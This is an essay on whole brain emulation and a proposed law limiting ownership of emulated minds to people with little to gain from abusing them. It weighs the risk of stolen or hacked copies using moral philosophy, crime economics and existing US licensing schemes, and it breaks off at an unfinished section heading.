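# Restricting who may own emulated minds, and the problem of stolen and hacked copies

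## What emulated minds are and why their owners have power over them

A whole brain emulation is software that reproduces a particular brain, human or animal, closely enough to behave as that brain would. Nobody has emulated a person's brain. If somebody does, the result may be a mind that consists of files and a running program, and whoever controls the computer will be able to copy, alter, torment or delete it.

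One proposed safeguard is a law that would let only low-incentive users, meaning people and organizations that stand to gain little from abusing an emulation, own or run one. Abuse here means treatment that harms the emulation itself, such as torment, forced work, or copying and alteration against its interests. Theft could undermine this law, because emulations are data and can be stolen. If a thief takes a copy, or a hacker seizes one on the machine where it runs, that copy may well end up with someone the law would have barred from owning or running it.

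### From a brain to a program

*Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), a technical roadmap from Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, gives the standard account of emulation. The procedure is to scan the structure of a particular brain in detail, build a software model from the scan, and run the model on suitable hardware.

Present scanning methods destroy the brain. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) describes the usual procedure. Technicians fix the dead tissue chemically, cut it into sections often only tens of nanometres thick, and image each section, typically with an electron microscope. Software then traces every neuron through the images, and people correct its mistakes. The result is a connectome, a map of which neurons connect to which. The map doesn't show how the neurons behave, so researchers also record activity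 in living brains and use the recordings to set the model's parameters. Finally, they give the model a simulated or robotic body so that it can sense and move.

Sandberg and Bostrom's working hypothesis is that a complete inventory of the brain's parts, plus the local rules for how each part changes from moment to moment, would be enough to emulate it. Somebody who didn't understand how the brain thinks could therefore build a working mind and have very little idea what was going on inside it.

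Sandberg and Bostrom also distinguish emulation from simulation. In their model, a brain in state *x*(*t*) at time *t* receives input *I*, produces output *O*(*t*) = *g*(*x*(*t*)), and moves to state *x*(*t*+1) = *f*(*I*, *x*(*t*)). A second system simulates the brain if, starting from nearly the same state and receiving the same inputs, it produces nearly the same outputs. It emulates the brain if its states also evolve by the rule *f*, allowing for a relabelling of the states. Real brains are noisy and probably chaotic, so no model could track one exactly for long. In practice, the looser standard is that the emulation should behave as the original might have behaved under the same noise.

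Zanichelli and colleagues illustrate the difference with a language model trained on someone's diary. It can imitate the writer's style and opinions, but if a user asks about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it will most likely make one up. An emulation would either have the memory or report that it had none. The difference also matters for ethics, because a program that has learned to write about pain gives weak evidence that it feels any. The evidence is much stronger, though not conclusive, if the program reproduces the causes of pain behaviour in a particular brain.

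### Files, running copies, owners and hosts

An emulated mind can exist in several forms. A stored scan consists of images and wiring data from which somebody could build a model. A snapshot is a saved state of a finished emulation, complete enough to restart or copy it. A running copy is an emulation that a computer is executing now. If emulations have experiences at all, presumably only running copies have them, but anyone with the right hardware can turn a snapshot into one or a thousand running copies.

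Snapshots also make it possible to bring back an emulation after someone destroys it. Anders Sandberg, the philosopher who began much of the ethical work on the subject, pointed out in Live Science's *Uploading the Mind* that an emulation could suffer a partial death this way, since it would be "restored from backup minus the memories since last backup". But snapshots also allow rewinding, in which a host returns an emulation to an earlier snapshot and runs it again with different inputs, as often as the host likes. The emulation remembers none of the earlier attempts.

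The owner, who holds legal title to an emulation, may be different from the host, who controls the computer it runs on. A hospital might own an emulation and rent the machines from a data-centre company, as firms now rent computing for their payroll. A rule that covers only owners would not restrict the host. A thief steals an emulation by copying it, usually leaving the original in place, so the owner may lose nothing and not notice the theft.

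### Whether an emulation would have experiences

*Ethics of brain emulations* (Sandberg 2014) lists the assumptions that must hold for an emulation to work as its proponents hope. Some are philosophical: minds depend on nothing beyond the physical (physicalism), a state is mental because of its causal role rather than what it is made of (functionalism), and a mind does not require a living organism (non-organicism). Others are empirical. Computers must be able to calculate what brains do. There must be a level of detail below which the brain's workings can be ignored, and scanners must be able to detect everything above it. Scanning and computing must also be affordable in practice. Sandberg treats emulation research as a way to test these assumptions, since nobody can settle them in advance.

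*Sims and Vulnerability* (Chomanski 2022), a philosophical paper on the ethics of creating emulations, reports Tyler Bancroft's argument that we have to consider the possibility that a computed brain is conscious. Neuroscientists generally take consciousness to be a product of the brain. Brain cells obey the laws of physics, mathematics can describe them to any precision, and computers can solve the equations. This seems a good reason to take the possibility seriously, but it does not show that a computed brain would be conscious. A computer can simulate a storm without producing any rain, and the argument leaves open whether simulating a brain would produce consciousness or only model it.

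Chomanski reports an argument from Eric Mandelbaum that if consciousness arises from the way neurons pass information back and forth between electrical and chemical formats, and the particular biological hardware is essential to it, then a model that copies the pattern of connections and firing would miss what matters. Chomanski draws the moderate conclusion that an emulation would need far finer detail than its proponents expect, perhaps below the level of the single neuron. If the biological material itself is essential, though, no software on ordinary chips will be conscious, however fine its detail. We could not tell from an emulation's behaviour which view is correct, because an emulation without experiences would still complain of pain whenever the original would have.

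Chomanski leaves the dispute open and assumes only that the chance of success is high enough to deserve serious ethical thought. Sandberg, quoted in Gizmodo's *Would it be evil to build a functional brain*, advises assuming that an emulated system could have the same mental processes as its original. The case for protecting emulations for their own sake depends on their having experiences. If they have none, a stolen copy cannot suffer, and the theft matters only for property, privacy and perhaps public safety.

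### Why emulations are so exposed

In a passage Chomanski quotes, Sandberg writes that anyone who can get into the system running an emulation can erase or change both its software and its mental states. The emulation's body survives only as long as certain hardware keeps working, and the emulation may have no control over that hardware. Emulations are also open to "undetectable violations such as illicit copying". Chomanski also quotes Eric Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza, who write of "godlike powers" over a being in a simulated world. The manager of such a world could adjust the being's psychology directly, send it disasters, or return to a save point and change its past.

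Anyone with access to the machine has this power, whether or not they legally own the emulated mind. The law can only influence who has that access.

Chomanski makes the idea more precise with a definition from the philosopher Nicholas Vrousalis. B is vulnerable to A if three conditions hold:

- B lacks something that B needs in order to flourish, or that is part of B's flourishing.
- B can get it only from A.
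- A is free to withhold it.

Control of computing time is the clearest example of power over an emulation. An emulation needs computing time to be more than a stored file, and it can get that time only from its host. Without some legal or technical restraint, the host can switch the emulation off at will.

Vrousalis treats a being as either vulnerable or not. Chomanski calls the case in which his conditions are fully met extreme vulnerability, and lets each condition vary by degree. B is less vulnerable when there are more independent suppliers, so an emulation that can move among twenty rival hosts is less vulnerable than one that cannot move (twenty hosts that all take orders from one company would presumably count as one). B is also less vulnerable when the need is less important. Losing a pleasant virtual garden matters less than losing the power supply. Finally, B is less vulnerable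 when the supplier has less discretion, for instance because a court can punish a host who shuts down an emulation without cause.

The definition fits deprivation better than it fits attack. It covers torment and secret copying only if we count being left alone as one of an emulation's needs. That is reasonable, but it reverses the first of Chomanski's scales. An emulation needs only one host to give it computing time, so more hosts make it safer, but it needs everyone with access to leave it alone, so more people with access make it less safe. This is the best reason to think a limit on who may hold emulations could help them, and it is also why a single leaked copy matters so much.

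Chomanski compares emulations to small children, who are similarly dependent but grow out of it. An emulation of an adult could have an adult's mind and still be as dependent as an infant for as long as it exists. Unlike an airline passenger, who agrees to depend on the pilot, it cannot have agreed to its dependence beforehand. Chomanski concludes that whether creating emulations is permissible depends largely on how far others can be trusted not to exploit them, which he treats as a question about institutions more than individual conscience. Emulated animals would be worse off in one respect, since they could not report abuse or ask to leave.

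### Two reasons to regulate

A government might regulate emulations to protect them from people, or to protect people from the misuse of emulations. Misuse is a worry because an owner who can copy one skilled worker many thousands of times gains a great deal of power over everybody else. Sandberg and Bostrom thought the economic impact of copyable brains could be immense.

The same measures, above all good computer security, often serve both aims. Eckersley and Sandberg (2014) found that open technology should make emulation safer if the computers that run emulations can be kept secure, but may make it more dangerous if insecurity is deep and unavoidable. They tentatively favoured open research and open-source code.

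The aims can also conflict. Sealing an emulation inside one heavily guarded facility, with no outside contact and an operator who can delete it at any moment, might protect the public very well, but it would also make the emulation about as vulnerable as a being can be by Vrousalis's definition. Restricting ownership to low-incentive users is mainly meant to protect the emulations, so it has to be judged chiefly by what it does for them.

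### How far the technology has come

As of late 2026, the largest brain that anyone has mapped completely and run as a model is a fruit fly's, and even that model is not an emulation in the strict sense. Schons, the project lead of the 2025 report, argues in the essay *Building Brains on a Computer* that a viable emulation needs a wiring diagram, certain non-neuronal cells and modulatory systems such as hormones, accurate neural activity, and wiring that changes with experience. No existing model has all of these.

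In March 2026 the San Francisco company Eon Systems showed a model of 139,255 fly neurons driving a simulated body that walked and groomed itself. According to Nexithon Technologies' *The Fly in the Machine* (2026), the model cannot form memories. A larger map followed in September. The MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology's *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system* (2026) reports that the map covers 166,700 neurons and took the equivalent of 44 years of human labour to reconstruct, and that anyone may use the dataset.

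People used it almost at once. *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (Mineault, 2026) describes hobbyists connecting models built from the map to video games, a robot and cryptocurrency trading, and at least one onlooker who complained that this was torture. Mineault, who writes about neuroscience and AI, answers that nobody has uploaded a fly and that the models are not conscious. The map records how many synapses join two neurons, but not the exact strength or delay of each synapse or the electrical properties of each cell. In one well-known fly model, every neuron has identical parameters, and a single constant, found by trial and error, scales all the connections. Most of the demonstrations whose code he could find also did not run a full loop from sensation to movement. He is probably right about the flies, but the episode gives some idea of how fast a brain model spreads once the data are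 public.

Much larger simulations exist, but they include much less biological detail. In 2024, researchers at Fudan University tested computing at human scale by simulating 86 billion neurons, the number in a human brain, on 14,000 graphics processors. According to Schons, the model ran at 1/120th of natural speed and covered about five minutes of brain time. It was nowhere near a copy of anyone, because the team had to guess the wiring from an MRI scan of one author's brain that was far too coarse to show single cells, and gave each neuron only a fifth to a tenth of the synapses it should have had.

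Schons expects an accurate emulation of a fly or a larval fish within three to eight years, a mouse in the 2030s, and a human by the late 2040s at a cost of tens of billions of dollars. He calls these budgets and dates optimistic, and his error bars for a human emulation extend another 20 to 50 years. Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* (May 2026) also puts a human emulation a few decades away. The forecasts are not independent, because the institute's article presents the same 2025 report, which one of the institute's investigators co-authored. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (November 2026) covered a plan to train a model of the human brain on five years of new data, and noted open questions about whether the plan is feasible or useful. A model trained that way may be closer to a simulation than to an emulation.

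Progress in AI could change all these dates. Schons doubts that it will speed the process up much, because so much of the work is handling tissue. The 2026 memo *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* agrees that a human emulation is unlikely before AI reaches general human ability. But it estimates that, with superintelligent AI doing the research, one would then take about six months if everything went right, and more realistically over a year.

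Schons also expects the first human emulations to be generic, because researchers will have to pool data from many brains. Such a model would stretch the definition of an emulation, which reproduces one particular brain. If it had experiences, it would be as vulnerable as a copy of a known person, and it would have no original person or family to object on its behalf.

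## Why the law might choose owners by their incentives

Chomanski asks whether it could ever be right to create a mind as dependent on other people as an emulation would be. He argues by analogy from cases in which nearly everybody would reach the same verdict, rather than from a general moral theory.

### The genie's offer

Chomanski imagines a device that someone could hide in a person's body. Whoever holds the remote control can change the person's mood, intelligence or personality, or kill them. The device never fails and nobody can destroy it. A host has roughly this power over an emulation.

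In Chomanski's case GENIE 1, Balthasar lives in a world with many frozen embryos that will probably never develop. A genie offers to turn one of them into a child with a high chance of a decent life, but the child will carry the device and Balthasar alone will hold the control. If he refuses, the embryo loses its chance. Everyone in this world, including Balthasar, always does what justice requires. Chomanski thinks the genie may make the offer and Balthasar may accept it, because nobody will misuse the control. The genie need not vet Balthasar or check on him later.

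GENIE 2 differs only in its people, who are thoroughly selfish and whose strongest wish is often to make somebody suffer. In this case, it would be wrong for the genie to make the offer and for Balthasar to accept it. Setting up a child protection service wouldn't help, because its inspectors would be as cruel as everyone else.

The child and the device are the same in both cases, so the difference in verdict must come from what people will do with the power. Real people fall somewhere in between. Chomanski assumes that most are mainly self-interested, and that a few resemble the inhabitants of each world. An ordinary Balthasar wouldn't go out of his way to hurt the child, but he might neglect or use it when its interests conflicted with his own. He might also not know how to look after it.

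Chomanski concludes from the cases that whether accepting the offer is permissible depends on how well constraints keep those who hold the power from abusing it. The constraints must also bind the lawmakers and inspectors, who are no more virtuous than the scientists. He doesn't say whether accepting the offer would be permissible in our world.

The analogy is questionable in one respect, because the embryo already exists and stands to gain a life, whereas an emulation doesn't exist until a laboratory builds it. Someone who doubts that we can benefit a being by creating it may think the genie cases make creation look too attractive. This doubt matters less for ownership, because an existing emulation needs protection whether or not anyone should have made it.

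### How close Chomanski comes to an ownership rule

Chomanski rejects leaving the creation of emulations unregulated, because that would let corrupt people dominate the minds they create. He also rejects a ban, which would give up the benefits of emulation and might encourage black markets run by unscrupulous people. He considers a middle course of monitoring, punishment and a licence to create emulations, which the authorities would refuse to anyone obviously unfit.

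Chomanski doubts that licences or monitoring would work. The licence resembles the philosopher Hugh LaFollette's proposal to license parents, and Chomanski repeats Christopher Freiman's objection that politics, not evidence, would often decide the standards. He expects politics to affect emulation licences in the same way, especially if creating emulations brings money or prestige. On monitoring, he cites studies that found no effect of mandatory reporting and child protection investigations on children's wellbeing. Children also have an advantage over emulations, since they usually have a bond with their parents. He is more hopeful about protectors who compete to have emulations as customers.

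His licence therefore covers the creation of emulations and tests for fitness. He does not propose limiting ownership to people with little to gain from abuse, and he says little about theft or hacking. He quotes Sandberg on illicit copying, and on encryption and tamper-resistant hardware as possible remedies, but replies that the same untrustworthy people would have to install and enforce these protections. In a footnote on secret laboratories, he argues that a project with many staff would be hard to hide and that protection agencies might find one through its energy use. He does not discuss what would happen to a stolen copy.

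The ownership rule thus extends his argument. Under it, a government could give power over emulations to people whose circumstances leave them little reason to abuse that power.

### Owning a person and owning a mouse

The word "own" is a problem when the emulation is of a human being, because international law defines slavery in terms of ownership. According to Allain's *Slavery Convention*, a note for the United Nations' legal library, states agreed in 1926 to define slavery as the condition of a person over whom someone exercises "any or all of the powers attaching to the right of ownership". A 1956 convention and the 1998 statute of the International Criminal Court use essentially the same definition.

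The 1926 convention defines slavery by the powers that somebody exercises over a person, so a government could not avoid the definition by calling owners "custodians" while still letting them sell their emulations. The convention's definition of the slave trade includes acquiring a slave in order to sell or exchange him. A market in human emulations would look very much like a slave trade, however carefully the government chose the buyers.

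All this applies only if an emulation is a "person", and the diplomats of 1926 did not have software in mind. In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) tentatively propose that two beings with the same functionality and the same conscious experience have the same moral status, whatever they are made of. An emulation would then have as strong a claim to freedom as the human whose brain was scanned. They would also forbid making a digital mind work without its informed consent, if it is capable of consenting. But they don't think consent is enough, because someone could engineer a mind to consent, or copy one unusually compliant individual to create an enormous underclass.

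Bryson (2015), in *Clones should not be slaves*, agrees that nobody should own a moral subject, but thinks that in practice we will own whatever we manufacture. She concludes that we should not manufacture moral subjects. She was writing about robots, whose designers can leave out the traits that would make them moral subjects. A faithful human emulation would have to include those traits, so her argument implies a ban on making such emulations.

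The law might be slow to adopt any of these writers' views. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) warns that digital people will by default have no legally protected rights, though there is a case for letting them hold property, make contracts and bring claims against humans. A 2016 response to Robin Hanson's book *The Age of Em*, published on the economics site Econlib, predicts that a large majority of emulations would effectively be slaves, because most people, and therefore their legal systems, wouldn't see them as human.

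If that prediction is right, an ownership rule might for a time be the best protection available to human emulations. It would also establish in law that they are property. A government could avoid this by choosing hosts and guardians for their weak incentives, without giving anyone title to the emulation or the right to sell it.

The rule fits emulated animals much better than emulated people. People already own animals, and Sandberg proposes judging the treatment of virtual animals by analogy with real ones. An emulated mouse can't sign a contract or choose its host, so someone has to be responsible for it. Emulated mice may also need the protection sooner, since Schons expects a mouse emulation well before a human one.

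Chomanski also gives a genie case about animals, called STRAYS. A city's stray kittens and puppies will all die before they can feel anything good or bad, unless a genie places them with willing families. As in the earlier cases, in a just world the genie may place them, in a cruel one it may not, and in ours it depends on the institutions. But Chomanski's preferred institution, competing protectors, probably won't work for animals, because an emulated cat can't hire a protection agency or apply for citizenship. He suggests instead that other people could sue on the cat's behalf and keep part of the damages.

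He is not confident in animal welfare law either. The main American statute, the Animal Welfare Act, excludes farm animals and the rats and mice that laboratories use most, and some scholars say the authorities under-enforce the protections it does provide. If neither the animal nor the existing law can do much to restrain an owner, the choice of owner matters a great deal.

Even a rule that covers only emulated animals assumes that owning them is permissible, which may be false. Chomanski takes no position on whether it is permissible to own pets in the real world, and notes that if it isn't, owning an animal would itself be abuse.

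### When an owner would abuse

The reasoning behind the rule comes from the economics of crime. *Crime and Punishment* (Becker 1974, first published in 1968) assumes that a person commits an offence if the expected benefit exceeds that of spending the same time and resources on something else. On this view, criminals offend because "their benefits and costs differ" from other people's, and they need not have unusual motives.

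A simple version for emulations needs four quantities, all but the third in dollars:

- *b* is what the owner would gain from abusing the emulation instead of treating it decently. It includes any pleasure in cruelty as well as profit.
- *m* is the owner's own aversion to abuse, measured as the smallest gain that would overcome it if there were no punishment.
- *p* is the probability that the authorities catch and punish the owner.
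- *F* is the cost of the punishment to the owner.

The owner abuses the emulation when

*b* > *m* + *pF*.

Ordinary law raises *pF* through more inspections or heavier penalties. Vetting people's character is an attempt to find owners with a high *m*. The ownership rule selects owners with a low *b*. The genie cases fit the same formula. In GENIE 1, everybody's *m* is too high for any gain to exceed it. In GENIE 2, *m* is zero, cruelty makes *b* large, and *p* is close to zero because the police are no better than the criminals.

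In an invented example, *m* is zero, so the owners have no scruples. If the authorities catch 5% of abusers and the punishment costs each of them $1,000,000, the expected punishment is 0.05 × $1,000,000 = $50,000. An animal sanctuary that could make $5,000 by abusing its emulations won't do it, but a firm that could make $90,000 will, because it can expect to come out $40,000 ahead.

To deter the firm by ordinary law, the government would have to catch more than 9% of abusers or raise the punishment above $1.8 million. The sanctuary would refrain from abuse even if the detection rate, *p*, fell to 1%. This is the main attraction of the rule, because abuse inside a computer is easy to hide and *p* may well be very low.

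Copying makes the firm harder to deter. Suppose it gains only $90 from each copy it abuses, but a court would punish it only once for the whole scheme. If the expected punishment is $50,000, the firm profits once it abuses more than 555 copies. Fining it for every copy would solve this only as long as the firm could pay the total.

The rule also keeps out owners who would have behaved well. In this example, a firm with $40,000 to gain from abuse is already safe under the ordinary law, and excluding it might deprive the public of useful medical research. The ideal cut-off would be *m* + *pF*, but a regulator can only guess at *m* and *p*.

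### Why not simply punish harder?

The law might choose owners by their incentives even though raising *F*, the size of the punishment, looks cheaper. Becker reports a common view among people with judicial experience that offenders respond more to the probability of punishment than to its size, and raising the probability costs money. In his model, policing costs more when a larger share of offences end in conviction and when there are more offences. Keeping the most tempted people from owning emulations would reduce the number of offences, so the same budget could secure convictions for a larger share of the rest.

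Harsh penalties can also backfire. Tena-Sánchez (2011), in *Exploring Mechanisms of Institutional Design wich Promote Compliance*, reviews work by the philosopher Philip Pettit and others on why. A large penalty may lead someone who has never thought of breaking a rule to start weighing the costs and benefits. Decent people may avoid a field that treats them as suspects, and firms may band together to share loopholes. In the model, a higher *F* may therefore lower *m*.

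Pettit advises screening people before threatening them. The parties to a lawsuit, for example, can reject a juror who has an interest in the outcome without accusing the juror of dishonesty, because the interest itself is a strong incentive to be unfair. The ownership rule uses the same idea, but screening jurors is easier than screening owners. A court only has to consider a juror's interest in one case for a few weeks, while an owner may keep an emulation for decades and find uses for it that nobody foresaw.

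Economists have applied similar reasoning to prisons, where inmates can't leave and outsiders can't easily see how well staff treat them. Hart, Shleifer and Vishny (1997), in *The Proper Scope of Government*, model a manager who puts effort *e* into cutting costs. The effort saves *c*(*e*) but does damage *d*(*e*) to quality (*b*(*e*) in the paper), and no contract can specify quality in enough detail to prevent it. Society does best if the manager stops where *c*′(*e*) − *d*′(*e*) = 1, when another dollar of effort would save only a dollar more than the damage it did. A private contractor who keeps the savings and ignores the damage continues until *c*′(*e*) = 1, which means more cost-cutting and a worse prison. A government employee, who receives only part of the benefit and needs approval for changes, has less reason to cut.

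Hart and colleagues assume that the damage from cost-cutting never exceeds the savings, though they accept that in reality it might. With emulations it easily could, since an owner might cause terrible suffering to save a little computing time. That strengthens the argument for weak incentives to cut costs.

The model also shows a drawback, because the private contractor has a stronger incentive to improve quality too. An owner who gains nothing from an emulated mouse's misery may also gain nothing from its contentment, and might leave it for years in a bare virtual box. Since a low *b* doesn't guarantee goodwill, a regulator who wants good care, not just an absence of profitable cruelty, would still have to look for owners with a high *m* or pay for improvements.

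### Whether a regulator could judge an owner's incentives

Some of the best evidence that the type of owner matters comes from American nursing homes, which also show how hard it is to classify owners. Gupta, Howell and colleagues studied about 12,400 for-profit homes between 2000 and 2017 in *Owner Incentives and Performance in Healthcare* (2021). Private equity firms, which buy companies with investors' money and usually a lot of debt, took over 1,674 of them. Healthier patients tended to go to these homes after the purchase, so a simple comparison would have been misleading. The researchers corrected for this by using patients' tendency to choose a home close to where they live.

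Gupta and colleagues found that going to a nursing home owned by private equity raised a short-stay patient's chance of dying during the stay or in the next 90 days by 11% of the average rate. Hours of care from nursing assistants fell by 3%. They conclude that restricting private equity purchases of nursing homes would save lives, other things being equal, but warn that it might also discourage people from opening new homes. The effects varied between patients, and an earlier study they cite, of five chains in Ohio, found little evidence that quality declined.

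This is good evidence that changing the owner changes how the residents fare. But all these homes were for-profit before and after the purchase, so a regulator who checked only that would have missed the change. The accounts wouldn't have helped much either, because reported net income stayed the same while fees to the new owners, rent and interest payments all rose, interest by more than 200%. An owner of emulations could likewise take its gains through a management contract or a sister company, so that on paper the emulations earned it nothing.

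Incentives also change after the regulator has checked them. Gupta and colleagues think that private equity homes would probably treat patients better if the government's payments rewarded better outcomes, so an owner's *b* depends partly on prices that other people set. If a drug company offers the sanctuary in the invented example $60,000 to run a painful experiment on its mice, the sanctuary's gain from abuse rises to $65,000, and the expected punishment of $50,000 no longer deters it. Its charter and staff may not have changed since it got its licence. A new director with large debts could have a similar effect.

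Money is only one kind of incentive. A charity that runs a laboratory may have no shareholders and still want publications badly enough to hurt the animals it emulates. Bostrom and Shulman point out that states, as well as profit-oriented firms, may lack the sympathies that usually restrain parents. The hardest case is somebody who enjoys cruelty. They may have a steady job, no debts and no commercial use for an emulation, and so would look like one of the safest owners in the country on a financial check. To keep them out, the regulator would have to judge character, which choosing owners by their incentives was supposed to make less important.

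The model also leaves out harm caused by ignorance. Chomanski's ordinary Balthasar might harm the child because he doesn't understand what it needs, and an owner who gains nothing from harm can make the same mistake. This mistake would be easy to make with an emulated animal, which can't explain what is wrong and may not be conscious.

Finally, the applicants with the most to gain from abuse have the most reason to get past the regulator. The firm in the example expects to make $40,000 from abuse after allowing for punishment, so it could profitably spend almost that much on lobbyists, lawyers or a charitable front. The sanctuary has no such profit to spend. Chomanski's worry that special interests would capture the licensing system is therefore especially serious for a rule meant to exclude those who would profit most from abuse.

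## Forms the restriction could take, and how similar licences have worked

How far such applicants get will depend partly on the form of the restriction. A legislature could ban emulations, let anyone who accepts inspection own one, or choose something in between. The table lists six options, starting with the strictest limits on who may deal with an emulation. The numbers in the last column are rough guesses.

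| Form | Who applies | What they must show | What inspectors check | What ends permission | Places lawfully holding copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on creation | Nobody | Nothing | Brain-scanning laboratories and large computers | There is none to end | None, or one for seized emulations |
| Closed list of custodians | Nobody after a fixed date | That they qualified before that date | Each custodian's machines and records | A breach, or the custodian's death or closure | 5 to 30 |
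| Licence by purpose | Laboratories, hospitals, sanctuaries | An approved project or a plan of care | Whether the use matches the licence | The end of the project, or some other use | Dozens to hundreds |
| Licence by vetting | Any person or organization | A clean record and little to gain from abuse | The owner's background and finances, then the premises | Expiry, a conviction or a new financial interest | Hundreds to thousands |
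| Supervised hosting | Hosts apply to the government, users to a host | Hosts: good security. Users: identity and project | The host's machines and whatever users take out | The host closes the user's account, or loses its own licence | A few, however many users |
| Open ownership with inspection | Nobody, but owners register | Where every copy is | How owners treat their emulations | Proof of abuse | No limit |

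Supervised hosting could admit thousands of users without creating more copies than a closed list would, because the users never hold a copy. The last column matters most for theft, since each extra holder is another place a copy can leak from.

### Bans and closed lists

Chomanski reports that the philosopher Thomas Metzinger wants an outright ban on research into artificial consciousness. People who propose such bans worry that researchers might unknowingly create suffering on an enormous scale. A ban would be fairly simple to enforce once the police had found an emulation, because they wouldn't have to judge how anyone had treated it.

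The law would have to define when a brain scan becomes an emulation, because laboratories will go on mapping brains for other reasons, and anyone can already use the map of the male fruit fly's brain. It would also have to specify what happens to an emulation that the police seize. Deleting it might kill the victim of the crime. The police could store it as a snapshot, but someone would have to guard the snapshot, so even a complete ban would probably need one lawful custodian.

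*Does preventive digital minds governance require a ban*, a 2026 essay about AI systems rather than emulations, points out that a ban could cover only certain kinds of mind, one country or a few years. A legislature might, for instance, ban human emulations but license mouse emulations. The essay adds that a ban could do a lot of good without stopping every case, as an imperfect vaccine does. That comparison overstates how well a local ban on emulations would work, though, because a single laboratory abroad could supply copies to everybody.

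The United States has tried something like a closed list for big cats. The Big Cat Public Safety Act of 2022 banned keeping lions, tigers and six other species as pets, except by people who already had them. According to the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service's *Registration closed at 11:59 p.m. on June 18, 2023*, these owners had 180 days to register, and nobody has been able to register since. Registered owners may not breed, buy or sell big cats or let the public touch them, and they must report within 10 days if a cat dies or moves. Owners who break the rules risk fines or prison, and the government can seize their animals.

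These conditions reduce the owner's reasons for abuse. Some exhibitors had made money by letting visitors handle the animals, and the Act took that income away. In the terms of the earlier model, the law lowered *b*, the gain from abuse, for existing owners, rather than restricting ownership to people whose *b* was already low. A law on emulations could do the same by forbidding custodians to sell them, copy them or hire them out. It would be harder to enforce, because a petting zoo has to advertise, while the owner of an emulated accountant could sell its work online without customers knowing who did it.

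Owners' compliance is hard to judge. The Act cited an estimate of 20,000 privately owned big cats. Undark's *Are 20,000 Big Cats Caged in the U.S.?* (2024) found that owners had registered about 100 cats. Big Cat Rescue's *Big Cat Coalition*, a page by a group that campaigned for the law, reports that 27 owners registered.

Most of the gap seems to come from a bad estimate. The PETA Foundation, an animal rights group, told Undark that the country had roughly 3,200 captive big cats. Nearly all were with exhibitors or in accredited zoos and sanctuaries, many of which the law exempts from registration. But the Fish and Wildlife Service doesn't know how accurate its own count is, and some campaigners are sure that other owners didn't register. Carney Anne Nasser, a lawyer who had written about the trade, compared the scheme to asking unknown sex offenders to register voluntarily. Without a reliable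 count from before the law, nobody can work out what share of owners obeyed it.

The list of big cat owners will also shrink by itself, because the animals die and their owners can't replace them. Emulations need not age, so a closed list of emulation owners would last indefinitely unless each permission ended when the owner died or, for an organization, closed.

### Licences by purpose

The other exceptions in the Big Cat Act depend mainly on what the holder does. They cover exhibitors with a federal licence in good standing, state universities and agencies, vets, and sanctuaries that meet the Act's conditions. Transporters may hold a cat only while taking it to someone who qualifies.

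Licences for drug research are narrower. American scientists who want to study Schedule I drugs, the most tightly controlled class, must register with the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA). DEA's *Schedule I Controlled Substances Research Information* explains how they can apply to amend an approved research plan (protocol) or add a supplemental one. A laboratory could likewise get a licence to run one emulated mouse in one set of experiments until a fixed date. A sanctuary's licence would have no end date but would not allow experiments.

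Someone would have to decide which purposes are good enough. Chomanski considers giving the job to institutional review boards, the committees that approve research on human subjects. He cites several studies that found no workable way to measure whether these boards protect anyone. He also cites one author who is much more critical. The boards might still stop the worst proposals, but a government couldn't tell from their record how many emulations they would protect.

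Lists of approved purposes also tend to leave out things nobody thought of. Some of the people Undark interviewed gave examples involving big cats. The Act appears to bar most people other than vets from touching the animals, but sanctuaries sometimes bring in dentists who normally treat humans. After a hurricane hit a Louisiana zoo in 2020, other zoos helped move its cougars. Rachel Garner, an independent researcher, fears that the paperwork would now hinder such help.

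If a data centre flooded, a technician who moved an emulation to a working machine elsewhere might be committing a crime unless the law made an exception for emergencies. But a thief could exploit that exception by faking an emergency. A regulator could get round both problems by approving a backup site for each emulation in advance, though this would add another place to guard.

### Licences by vetting

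The Federal Select Agent Program, which covers dangerous microbes and toxins such as anthrax and ricin, is the most thorough of the American schemes. It requires an organization to submit details of its building, the agents it wants, the work it plans and everyone who will have access. The organization can get a certificate only after inspectors visit. At least every three years, it must renew its registration and the FBI checks everyone with access.

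At the end of 2024, 230 organizations were on the register, with 8,902 approved people, or almost 40 per organization. The number of organizations would therefore be a poor guide to how many people might copy an emulation under a similar scheme. The programme carried out 196 inspections that year and did not suspend or revoke any registrations.

The personal checks exclude very few people. In 2024 the programme gave 4,210 approvals and barred 18 people, which is normal for recent years. Seven of the 18 were in the country unlawfully and six had a serious criminal conviction. Four appealed, and all lost. The small number may mean that the checks deter unsuitable people from applying, or that laboratories don't hire them. But the FBI only searches electronic records for a fixed set of disqualifying facts, so a scientist with a clean record and an offer from a foreign buyer would pass. The small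 number therefore doesn't show that the other applicants had little to gain from misuse.

None of these schemes tests an owner's incentives as the ownership rule would. Still, only 17% of the organizations on the select agent register are commercial, and none of the eight approved for laboratories at the highest level of containment is a company. This is probably mainly because of cost and lack of demand. If early emulations are as expensive as Schons expects, their first owners may also be mostly universities and government agencies, regardless of the law, and companies would start buying them as the price fell.

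The programme is slow, even though it is small. It reviewed 15 new applications in 2024 and approved seven, one of which dated from 2019. A firm with a lot to gain from abuse could wait five years for approval, but an animal sanctuary might not be able to.

Vetting gets less thorough as a scheme grows. The DEA registers doctors and pharmacies as well as researchers. The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General (2026) found that the agency had no quality assurance to make sure its registrations were complete and accurate. The agency also left medical practitioners out of its yearly plan of scheduled investigations. The Inspector General reports that 81 specialists were processing applications for the whole country as of July 2025. They check each applicant's Social Security number, criminal background, state licence and address. The fee for a researcher is $296, too little to pay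 for much of an inquiry into an applicant's debts and business interests.

A regulator could save effort by vetting some applicants more strictly than others. *Does preventive digital minds governance require a ban* suggests tiered licences for AI systems, with heavier demands on developers whose systems are more likely to matter morally. For emulations, a government might register the owners of flies without vetting them, vet the owners of mice, and restrict ownership of human emulations to a closed list. The regulator could then spend most of its time where a mistake would do the most harm. The bottom tier is the weak point, because if flies do suffer, their owners could run millions of them with hardly any supervision.

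### Access without possession

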